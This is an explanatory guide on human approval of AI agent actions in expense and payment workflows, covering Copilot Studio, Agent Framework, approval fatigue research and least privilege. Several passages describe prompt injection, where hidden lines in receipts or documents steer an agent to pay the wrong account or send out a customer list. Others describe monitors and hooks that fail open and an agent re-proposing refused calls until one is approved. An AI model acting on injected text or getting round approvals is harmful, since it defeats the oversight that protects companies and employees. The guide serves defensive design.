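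She can probably tell which infrastructure she has by checking the flow's trigger for the express mode switch. Microsoft says the switch appears only in upgraded environments, and both features depend on the new infrastructure. It is still worth filing a test claim in the channel employees will use, having a colleague wait five minutes before approving it, and seeing whether the agent reports the decision. She should then repeat the test, sending the agent another message during the wait.

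### "Flow completed" before anyone has decided

Microsoft notes that if the environment does not support asynchronous responses, the agent may immediately receive "flow completed" while the flow is still running in the background. This can have serious consequences for an approval. For example, if the agent has asked a flow to reimburse a hotel bill, it is likely to tell the employee that his claim has gone through before the manager has opened the request.

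With an expense claim, the harm is mostly confusion, and perhaps an angry email if the manager says no. The harm is greater when the agent has another step to carry out. Suppose a travel agent built this way calls a flow to get a manager's approval for a business flight, then books the flight with a second tool when the flow finishes. If the agent receives "flow completed" after a few seconds, it may book immediately. When the manager rejects the request the next morning, the flow ends as rejected, but the company already has a ticket it cannot return. The flow's history won't show the problem, because the approval itself worked correctly.

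The booking should be inside the flow, after the approval, for the same reason as the payment. If the agent needs to know the status, the flow can return it as a text value such as "pending", "approved" or "rejected". The maker can instruct the agent to treat a request as approved only when it receives "approved". This instruction only guides a language model, so it is a weaker safeguard than putting the action in the flow.

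By default, the agent uses the flow's output to write its own answer to the employee, but the maker can write the message instead by selecting "Send specific response". Employees won't mistake a message such as "Your claim is waiting for your manager's approval" for a promise of payment.

Microsoft also suggests removing the "Respond to the agent" action from the flow so that the agent answers as soon as it has started the flow. This is less suitable for approvals because the agent is told only that the flow has started. According to Microsoft's guide to combining flows with agents, a flow without this action will also not appear among the agent's tools. An early reply that states the status avoids both problems.

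### Requests nobody answers

The manager may be on leave or may have overlooked the request, but the flow cannot wait for her indefinitely. Microsoft says a flow can run for at most 30 days. Jones (2026), in *Power Automate's 30-Day Run Limit*, quotes the same figure from Microsoft's limits page as it stood on 24 August 2026. Microsoft's *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service* described the limit in 2019.

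The 30 days count from the start of the run and include time spent waiting for approvals. If a claim needs approval from the manager and then from finance, and the manager takes 25 days, finance has five days left. Jones notes that moving a later stage into a separate flow does not help if the first flow still has to wait for it. After 30 days, any step that is still waiting times out.

In an ordinary Power Automate approval, the next step normally runs only if the approval finished successfully, so a timeout does not lead to a payment. But nobody tells the employee about the timeout unless the maker has added a branch for it. Bertram advises setting a much shorter time limit on the approval, such as three days, and using the "Configure run after" setting to add a branch that runs only when the approval "has timed out". That branch can send a new request to a backup approver and log the timeout.

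For a purchase approval, Jones suggests sending a reminder after two business days, escalating the request to someone else after four and letting it expire after seven. A company can test the expiry branch by setting the time limit to a few minutes in a trial copy of the flow. Otherwise it may not find out that the branch is empty until a real request has expired.

Microsoft's documentation describes no reminders for multistage approvals, so a maker may need a second flow to send them. Jones recommends keeping a list of open requests, each with the date of its next action. The second flow runs on a schedule, looks for requests whose date has passed, and sends a reminder or escalates. It has to check first that the request is still open, or managers will get reminders about claims they have already dealt with. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24, in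 each case only if the workflow is still waiting.

Escalation can also leave two people with a request for the same claim. If the backup approver approves it on Thursday and the manager returns and approves it on Friday, a badly built process could pay the hotel bill twice. The flow should therefore check, before it pays, whether somebody has already settled, cancelled or changed the claim. The maker also has to make sure that the backup approver is not the employee who filed the claim.

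Some approvals need more than 30 days, for instance when a committee meets every two months. For these, Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate* recommends storing the approval in Dataverse, Microsoft's database service for business applications, and using two flows. One sends the request and can then end, and the other runs the business logic on the response. This method uses an older action, "Create an approval (v2)", so a maker who wanted AI stages and conditions would presumably have to build them herself.

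### Why silence should count as refusal

Software products handle unanswered requests differently. In the automation product BlinkOps, a step that is waiting for a person can stay paused for up to 14 days. If nobody has answered by then, BlinkOps marks the step as completed and the workflow continues. An Okta flow ends if it has waited 30 days for a response, according to Okta's *Workflows system limits*. A BlinkOps workflow could therefore pay an expense claim that nobody looked at, unless its maker added a check of the answer. An Okta flow would end without paying it.

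A programmer can also create the more dangerous behaviour by accident. Cloudflare's timeout example treats an empty answer as an expired request and stops with an error, but its basic expense example leaves this check out. After `waitForApproval`, the basic example logs the approver's name and processes the expense. If the function returns an empty answer after seven days, as the timeout example implies, the log would contain "Approved by: undefined" and the expense would go through. A programmer who copied only the basic example would probably not notice until an approver failed to answer.

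An unanswered request should count as a refusal, because the manager may not have seen it. If silence meant approval, the check would be weakest when managers were on holiday, and an employee could get a doubtful claim approved by filing it then. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because an employee whose claim expires can file it again, while the company may never recover a payment it should not have made.

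Bertram would allow a process to settle low-risk items automatically after a timeout if the organisation accepts and documents that outcome. That is defensible for a €15 taxi receipt, but a company that would pay the claim anyway after three days without a reply gains little by asking the manager first. It could use a rule to approve such claims instead.

The argument is harder to apply where waiting does damage. If software detects that somebody has stolen an employee's password, it may be worse to leave the account open for days than to lock it without permission. In that case, it is better to lock the account immediately and ask a person whether to unlock it. If nobody answers, the account stays locked, which is safer.

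An unanswered claim should still be recorded as "expired" instead of "rejected", since the manager has not judged it. The employee then knows he can file it again without changing anything. The company can also count how many requests expire each month, and a high number would suggest it has too few approvers or asks them about too many things.

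## Approval attached to a single tool call

An approval step inside a flow has no effect when the agent pays through a different tool. A tool-call approval on that tool would hold the payment after the model has chosen the tool and filled in its inputs but before the tool runs.

### How Agent Framework holds a call

Agent Framework is Microsoft's library for building agents in C# or Python. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* shows how to mark a function as needing approval. Python programmers set `approval_mode="always_require"` on the function, and C# programmers wrap the function in an object that has the same effect.

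1. The employee asks for €640 for a hotel.
2. The model chooses the payment function and fills in the payee and the amount.
3. The framework does not run the function. It ends the run and returns a pending request, which contains the function's name and the model's inputs.
4. The application around the agent shows this request to a person.
5. The application passes the answer back as true or false, in the same session.
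6. If the answer is true, the framework runs the function. If it is false, the framework skips the function and tells the model that the call was rejected. In both cases the model then continues the conversation.

The model does not control step 3. According to the independent tutorial *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework*, the model is given all its tools in one list, which does not show which of them need approval. An instruction such as "always ask before you pay" is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may fail to follow it in a long conversation, or a hidden line in a receipt may override it. That hidden line could still make the model propose a payment to the wrong account, but it could not make the framework skip the pause.

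However, the framework does not check that a person gave the answer. One of Microsoft's samples, which handles several requests in a row, sets every answer to `True` and has a comment telling the programmer to replace this with real input. If the programmer forgot, the agent would approve all its own payments, even though the code appears to contain an approval step. Microsoft's complete example is safer because it asks for "y" or "n" and treats anything except "y" as a refusal.

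Microsoft's hosting service for agents, Foundry Agent Service, leaves similar work to the programmer. It can keep a run paused but has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, so the application has to verify who is answering and save what that person saw (Bertram, 2026, *Azure Human Approvals*). If the service accepts a shared key, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund. Bertram therefore switches off key access before building anything else, then tests that the old key fails, because the service may keep accepting it for minutes or hours.

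The framework also sets no deadline for an answer. The tutorial advises programmers to add one in the application and treat expiry as a rejection. The sample in El Bruno's *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026) allows five seconds for an answer, asks up to five times and then denies the call. Five seconds is enough for a demonstration but hardly enough for someone who wants to open a receipt before answering.

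### What the approver sees and what a refusal does

The approval request shows the inputs the model produced, which may differ from what the employee asked for. The tutorial warns that a model can invent an order number or pick the wrong account. It recommends also showing the approver the preceding message, and having the application validate the inputs even after approval. For the €640 hotel bill with a €200 advance, a request to pay €640 looks correct to an approver who cannot see that the employee mentioned the advance.

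A model can also request several calls at once. The application may then offer one button for all of them. This is quicker, but an approver who objects to one payment out of six has to refuse the other five too. Separate buttons take more work to build but are better for payments.

After a refusal, the model may apologise, suggest something else or propose the same call again. El Bruno's sample keeps a denial in force for the rest of the user's prompt and limits how many rounds of approval the model can start. Without such a limit, an agent could keep asking until somebody approved the call by mistake.

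Refusing a call does not undo earlier calls either. If the agent has already created a placeholder transaction and a person then refuses the transfer, the placeholder stays in the accounts until someone removes it. The programmer has to write separate code for that clean-up.

### The two approval settings in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio's older setting for approving a single tool call is "Ask the end user before running", which makers find among the tool's additional details. It is set to "No" by default. Microsoft recommends turning it on in sensitive or regulated fields and for tools that make changes on the user's behalf. The maker can write the confirmation message as plain text or design a card. The message should include the values the agent is about to use, because a user who sees only "Shall I go ahead?" can't notice a wrong amount.

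In a roadmap entry of 1 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a newer approval setting with more response options. Makers switch it on for a particular tool in a particular agent. Before each call, the agent pauses and shows what it is about to do. The person can approve the call, approve for the session or deny it. Microsoft gives sending emails, closing tickets and processing payments as examples, and says the check works independently of the agent's instructions.

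It is unclear whether this setting has shipped. The entry says Copilot Studio "now" lets makers require approval, but lists the feature as in development, with general availability planned for September. Microsoft was still calling multistage approvals a preview months after their planned release, so the September date is weak evidence that this setting is available. Makers should check for the setting in their environment before designing a process that depends on it.

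Makers turn the new setting on for one agent at a time, so a maker who adds the same payment connector to a second agent may not know that the first agent requires approval. In Agent Framework, developers set the approval requirement on the function, so every agent that uses that function pauses for approval.

### Hooks and monitors that run before a call

Copilot Studio can also run a workflow automatically before a tool call. This feature, called hooks, has been in preview since late September 2026 for agents on the newer harness. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, explains that a "Pre tool use" hook can deny a call, change its inputs or add context for the model. In his example, the hook denies any email to an address outside the company and returns a reason. The model receives the reason and can offer the user a draft to send manually.

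Putting a manager's approval inside such a hook would probably be dangerous. If the hook's workflow fails, times out or returns something unreadable, the agent carries on as if there were no hook. If a manager took an hour to answer, the agent would most likely have made the payment already.

Hooks are more useful for rules that can be applied without a person's judgment. For example, a hook on the payment connector could deny every payment above €500 and direct the agent to the "Reimburse expense" flow, which includes a manager approval step. The finance system would still need its own limit in case the hook fails.

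An earlier feature, which Microsoft introduced in 2025, lets companies connect monitoring software, such as Microsoft Defender, to check an agent's planned actions. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025), the monitor receives the plan, the chat history and the tool inputs, and has one second to block the action. Here too, the agent proceeds if no response arrives in time. A person could not review the action in one second, so the check is purely automatic.

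Gomez thinks a conversational product should continue after a failure by default. That is reasonable for a hook that only writes a log, since a logging failure should not stop an employee from asking about the travel policy. It is the wrong default for a payment, because the employee can wait until someone has repaired the workflow.

### Which calls should need approval

If an agent asks about every call, people soon stop reading the requests, so the maker has to choose which calls need approval. A common choice is to let the agent read data freely but have it ask before it changes anything. Agent Framework supports this for tools on a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The programmer lists the operations that need approval. In the tutorial's example for GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code, the agent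 must ask before it creates or deletes an issue or merges code, but it can read without asking.

Such a list can go out of date. If the server's owner adds an operation that deletes a whole project, the agent will presumably run it without asking until someone adds it to the list. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes the opposite default for MCP tools, which need approval unless the developer decides otherwise. If the developer forgets a setting, the agent may ask unnecessarily, but it won't delete a project without approval. Anthropic's own prebuilt tools run without asking by default. Anthropic also has an "auto" policy, under which its server evaluates each call and runs it, denies it or asks a person.

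Reading data can be harmful. An agent that looks up the wrong payroll record can show an employee a colleague's salary, and that disclosure can't be undone. The division between reads and changes also ignores size, since a €15 taxi fare and a €15,000 invoice are both changes. An approval on the payment tool would apply to both unless the maker added a condition on the amount.

### Supervising an agent that uses a computer

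Some agents work through a computer's screen, clicking and typing as a person would. An approval for the whole tool would come too early, before the agent had opened the page and anyone could know which buttons it would press. Copilot Studio therefore has a feature called human supervision, which lets the agent pause mid-task to ask for confirmation or missing information. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation labelled it a preview.

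In this feature, the model's own behaviour triggers the pause. Microsoft warns that a request may not appear when a person would want one, and tells companies not to rely on these requests as a "safety fail-safe". An agent entering the hotel claim on a finance website might stop to ask for the cost centre, then press "Pay" without asking anyone. Human supervision is therefore a much weaker check than a tool-call approval, although both send a person a request and wait.

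The reviewer receives an email in Outlook with the agent's name, a link to the conversation and a deadline, and types "Yes" or "No" or supplies the missing information. She can also answer in the agent's activity panel if the company has turned that on. If nobody answers, the agent stays paused and stops at the deadline, so an unanswered request does no harm. The model may also generate a request for a password or a card number. Microsoft tells reviewers not to provide these, partly because the company's systems may store the answers.

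Microsoft says that only the maker of the tool receives requests, even though makers fill in a list of reviewers. If the tool runs on end-user credentials (the sign-in details of the person using the agent), requests go to whoever set up the connection, and only if that person is also on the list. A finance manager on the list may therefore assume that the agent never needs help, when its questions are going to someone else.

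### Who gives the answer

An approval prompt in a chat usually goes to the person who made the request. "Ask the end user before running" is designed to do this. The approval on Microsoft's roadmap appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams, which suggests that it also goes to that person. In a workflow, the maker typically sends the approval request to someone else, such as a manager.

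The employee is the best person to check whether the agent understood him, because he knows that he has already received €200 and his manager may not. But the prompt cannot replace the manager's approval, since an employee who has invented the hotel stay will still confirm the payment. For larger claims, it makes sense to ask the employee to confirm the amount first and then send the request to the manager.

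A tool-call approval can also go to a third party. The business software company Creatio offers both routes, according to its *Set up tool confirmation*. With "self-confirmation", the person in the chat has five minutes by default to answer before the request goes to a designated approver. With "delegated approval", the request goes straight to the approver, and the person in the chat never sees the prompt. The approver has 60 minutes by default. If the approver refuses or does not answer, the agent continues without running the tool.

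Only delegated approval requires someone other than the requester to approve the call. Under self-confirmation, an employee who answers within five minutes approves his own request, and the designated approver is never notified. The fallback helps when the employee has left the chat, but it does not protect against a false claim.

Creatio's administrators can apply a policy to one agent or to every agent in the workspace. A new policy starts in "Observe" mode, in which Creatio records the calls it would have stopped but lets them run. This mode is a sensible way to find out how many approval requests a policy would create. But if an administrator chooses an approver, saves the policy and forgets to switch it to "Enforce", the calls will still run without approval.

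The two kinds of approval also suit different waiting times. An employee can confirm an amount in seconds, and the agent can drop the tool call if the employee closes the chat. A manager may need days to decide, so that approval fits better in a workflow. Cloudflare has the programmer set an expiry time for approvals of single connector calls.

### What "approve for the session" gives up

With an ordinary approval, the person decides on one call whose details she can see. If she approves for the session, she also allows calls the model has not yet proposed. Microsoft's roadmap entry does not specify how long a session lasts or whether the approval covers later calls with different inputs.

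In a June post, Microsoft (2026) described two kinds of standing approval in Agent Framework. One covers every later call to the same tool, and the other covers only calls with exactly the same inputs. Both last for the session. The table shows what would happen after someone approved a payment of €40 to Anna.

| Next payment the agent proposes | Single approval | Standing approval, same inputs | Standing approval, any inputs |
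|---|---|---|---|
| €40 to Anna again | Asks | Pays | Pays |
| €400 to Anna | Asks | Asks | Pays |
| €40 to Ben | Asks | Asks | Pays |

The narrower option does not stop an agent from making the common mistake of sending the same payment twice. Because the inputs match, the second payment goes through without a request for approval. Even this option is too permissive for payments unless the finance system detects duplicates. It is better suited to an action that does no harm when repeated, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed".

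A standing approval that covers any inputs also covers tool calls prompted by content the agent reads later. An employee might approve a harmless email and choose "for the session" to avoid further prompts. Later in the session, the agent opens a document with hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent follows them, nobody gets an approval request, because the email tool already has permission.

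In the comment piece *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky argues that an approval should apply only to the transaction the person saw. In his example, an employee approves an order for machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. He thinks the system should then cancel the approval and ask again. He also suggests time limits, such as five minutes for one narrowly defined action.

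This is the right rule for payments and for messages to people outside the company. It would be tiresome when an agent looks up 30 orders in a row, and approving the whole session adds little risk there. Microsoft's entry does not mention a way for makers to remove the session option for particular tools. If there is none, a maker should assume that some users will choose it the first time they see it, and put a second check behind any tool where that would be harmful.

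### When nobody is in the chat

An agent that starts on a schedule or when an email arrives may run with no user present. According to slides from UT Austin, unattended systems "have no one to ask", and approval exists only where someone has built it. If an agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox at night and calls a payment tool that needs approval, the company has to have decided beforehand what should happen.

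Products differ in whether they pause for approval before a tool call. According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, GitHub's coding agent has all its tool permissions in advance when it runs in the cloud, and shows no prompts. By default, a firewall limits the damage it can do by letting it reach only GitHub and Copilot addresses. A company could not use the same restriction for an agent that pays suppliers, because that agent has to reach the finance system. NinjaCat, a vendor of agent software, is more cautious. According to its *Human-in-the-Loop (v1)*, a scheduled run that reaches a tool marked "Needs Approval" pauses and shows the status "Awaiting approval" until someone allows or denies the call.

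Microsoft's roadmap entry does not explain what the new Copilot Studio approval does when there is no chat. The agent might wait, fail or skip the tool, so a maker should test this with a payment to an internal account. For unattended work, it is safer for the agent only to prepare the payment and for a workflow to send it after a named person approves it. Overnight invoices then remain unpaid until that person reviews them in the morning.

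## How well people review what an agent asks them to approve

Holding overnight invoices until the morning helps only if the reviewer notices the bad ones. Most measurements of how often reviewers notice errors come from programming and medicine, where researchers can plant an error and know the right answer. None of the studies discussed here tested managers on expense claims, so applying their figures to business approvals takes some judgement.

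### How often people approve

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to them. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

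A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If three requests in every hundred are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of requests, and so does someone who rejects three at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users click without reading, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is weak evidence of careless clicking, because users may reject a plan when they prefer another approach, which doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous command.

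Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. A manager who reads contracts carefully may likewise approve an agent's requests without close review. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

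A company can't tell good reviewers from careless ones unless it knows how many of the requests were bad. It can have a second person recheck some of the approved requests, or plant bad requests and count how many the reviewer refuses. The time spent on each decision is also a clue, since a reviewer who approves a four-page hotel bill in two seconds can't have read it.

### Tests with planted errors

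Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue seems to matter, though most testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

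Anthropic published this result to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. A finance manager releasing real money has more reason to be careful, so her catch rate may well be higher than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to her, particularly if she approves invoices in large batches.

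An experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), reported in *Bias in the Loop*, is closer to office work. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, some with deliberate errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

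Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which emissions counted, although every screen showed a summary of those rules. A manager would probably notice a claim for €640 with a receipt for €460 more often than a minibar charge that the travel policy excludes.

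Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they marked fewer suggestions as wrong, whether or not the suggestions contained an error. Their overall accuracy did not fall, but for payments a missed error usually costs more than an unnecessary question. A manager who can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse may be less likely to refuse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75.

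Reviewers also judge their own performance poorly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made an automatic check fail, and others, the silent faults, did not. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

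Participants readily noticed the faults that made the check fail. A company can apply this to approvals by having the flow compare the amount on the form with the total on the receipt and mark any difference in the request. Feedback may also help. Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice could explain part of the improvement, but telling a reviewer which errors she missed takes little effort.

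### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

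Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors with such training. After statistical adjustment, those who saw some flawed recommendations from a language model scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than those who saw only correct ones.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), however, found much weaker evidence of automation bias where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. The results of the emissions experiment may therefore not apply directly to finance departments. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and they still followed wrong suggestions. A manager who knows her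 team's travel is more likely than a stranger to spot an invented trip. If the agent has been right for weeks, though, she may trust it as the radiologists trusted their system after ten correct ratings.

### Whether to show the AI's recommendation first

An AI recommendation often improves decisions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers and found that people working with generative AI did better on average than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did most of the analysis, with only small human audits, and results varied widely between experiments.

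The order in which people see information also matters. In an experiment on product ratings, *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people more when they came before other customers' reviews than after. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a similar effect among doctors, who deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

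The alternative is to have the person and the AI judge separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the two methods on ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements of news headlines. In the first, a person saw the AI's advice before making the final decision. In the second, the person and the AI decided independently, and a second person settled any disagreement. The researchers calculated the second method's results from decisions people had made without advice. The second method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

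The second method did worse in disagreements where the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the advice and disagreed with it kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The second method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

For a payment, a wrong approval is usually worse than a wrong refusal, so a company shouldn't let a second reviewer and an AI outvote a manager who has objected. It can instead pay only if the manager and the AI both approve, having judged the claim independently. The manager should therefore record her decision before she sees the AI's. If an AI stage has already screened the claim, she can't judge it independently, because she knows that any claim reaching her has probably passed. The request could at least leave out the AI's verdict and show only specific discrepancies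 that she can check.

### What a request has to show

A reviewer can't find an error if the request leaves out the facts that would reveal it. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells an agent with built-in approvals, recommends five pieces of information. For an employee who paid €640 for a hotel after receiving a €200 advance, they might be:

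- **Target:** the employee's bank account, with a note of whether it matches the one on file.
- **Present state:** the company has already paid €200 towards this trip.
- **Exact change:** a payment of €440.
- **Reason:** two nights in Lyon for a client meeting, at a total cost of €640.
- **Source:** links to the receipt and the employee's original message.

A request should also show whether the company can reverse the action, so that the reviewer knows when to take more time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing this for coding agents.

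Many approval prompts don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. In office work, a request to "update supplier record" might similarly not mention a new bank account.

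The agent should not be the only source of this information. The flow can take the bank account and the advance from the finance system and have the model write only the reason. Anthropic takes a similar precaution with the automatic check in Claude Code, which receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. This is partly so that the agent's explanations could not lead the check to a bad decision. In tests, the check performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. Explanations may sway people in the same way, so the request should give the facts before the reason.

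Presenting approval requests more clearly may save reviewers time without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that redesigns its approval requests should therefore test them with planted errors, because reviewers who like the new design may not be catching more mistakes.

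### How much one person can check

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 requests a day, or 2,000 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose also that 2% of them are bad and that she never refuses a good one. These numbers and the catch rates in the table are invented.

| | Quick look at all requests | Careful look at all requests | Careful look at the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed per day | 100 | 100 | 20 |
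| Time per request | 30 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time per day | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Bad requests among those reviewed, per month | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Share of these caught | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Bad requests caught per month | 20 | 36 | 27 |
| Bad requests missed per month | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| Acceptance rate of reviewed requests | 99.0% | 98.2% | 93.3% |

The quick reviewer misses five times as many bad requests as the careful one, but a company that looked only at acceptance rates would hardly notice, because the two rates differ by less than a percentage point. The reviewer in the last column is no more careful than in the column before, but her acceptance rate is lower because 7.5% of the requests she sees are bad instead of 2%.

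Carefully reviewing every request takes most of a working day, which few managers can spare. Carefully reviewing only the riskiest fifth takes ten minutes a day more than glancing at every request and catches seven more bad requests a month. That gain depends on the rule that selects the requests. In this example, if fewer than 23 of the 40 bad requests are in the selected fifth, glancing at every request catches more.

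### Replies to approval fatigue

The simplest response is to send fewer requests. A company can stop asking about actions that only read harmless data or that anyone can undo. It can also ask a reviewer to approve a whole plan at the start, though the reviewer must then trust the agent to follow it. A product might offer to stop asking after someone has approved the same action many times, or let the user approve it for the session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to finish work, so a long run of approvals is weak evidence that the reviewer trusts the action.

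Risk thresholds reserve the reviewer's time for requests where a mistake would be expensive. The amount is easy to test, but alone it is a poor guide to risk. A €90 payment to a bank account added yesterday may deserve more attention than a €900 payment to a hotel the company uses every month. A threshold that also covers new payees and changed bank details would probably catch more of the bad requests.

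An AI can also do the screening. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described risk-adaptive screening, which varies checks with the risk, as still academic. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, already came close to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), auto mode entered preview in March and general release in July. It lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones, after which the agent tries another way or asks the user.

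In Anthropic's test with the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An AI screen for payments would need its own tests, since a false invoice may look much more ordinary than a command that deletes a database.

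Checking a sample of decisions afterwards suits small claims, but a small sample reveals little when bad requests are rare. The quick reviewer in the table approves 1,980 requests a month, 20 of them bad. A random sample of 100 would contain one bad request on average, and none in about one month in three. Planted requests measure a reviewer's catch rate with far fewer checks, provided the company makes sure they can't lead to a payment.

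A second reviewer helps most if she checks for different things than the first. Two people who each catch half of the bad requests would together catch three quarters of them, or 30 of the 40 in the example, if their mistakes were unrelated. But if neither knows the rule about minibar charges, both will miss the same claims. Each may also assume the other has checked the receipt. It is better to have the manager confirm that the trip took place and someone in finance check the policy and the bank account, with neither seeing the other's decision first.

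### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. An approval step would meet these requirements poorly if reviewers lacked the time or information to judge what they were approving.

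Awareness alone seems to offer little protection. The doctors in the diagnosis trial had received training in AI and still did worse when given flawed advice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't show that awareness made anyone careless.

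The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary of the original proposal, lists Article 14 among the provisions affected. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the adopted dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Both dates fall on the second of the month. Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Article 14 from December 2027, but an agent that only prepares expense claims probably would not.

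## Credentials, identities and policies that limit an agent

Even careful reviewers approve some bad requests, so a company also has to decide what an agent can do after a request is approved. If the account behind the payment connector can pay only employees, and no more than €1,000 a day, a mistaken approval can't send €15,000 to a stranger. These limits also apply when an agent acts without sending anyone an approval request.

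### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out the main ideas long before language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for secure systems. Under least privilege, all programs and users have only the permissions their work requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. They also argued that a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it.

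The "reissued" €640 payment in the expense example went wrong on two of these points. The agent needed only to resend payments that had bounced, but its connector let it pay anyone. The connector also gave the agent a route to the finance system that the manager's approval didn't cover.

Hardy described a related problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills, although the user had no permission to change that file. The compiler is the deputy in the title because it used its own permissions on behalf of a user who lacked them.

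An agent is even easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler, which expected a file name in a particular place. An agent takes instructions as ordinary text, so it may mistake a line in an invoice for an instruction.

### Maker-provided and end-user credentials

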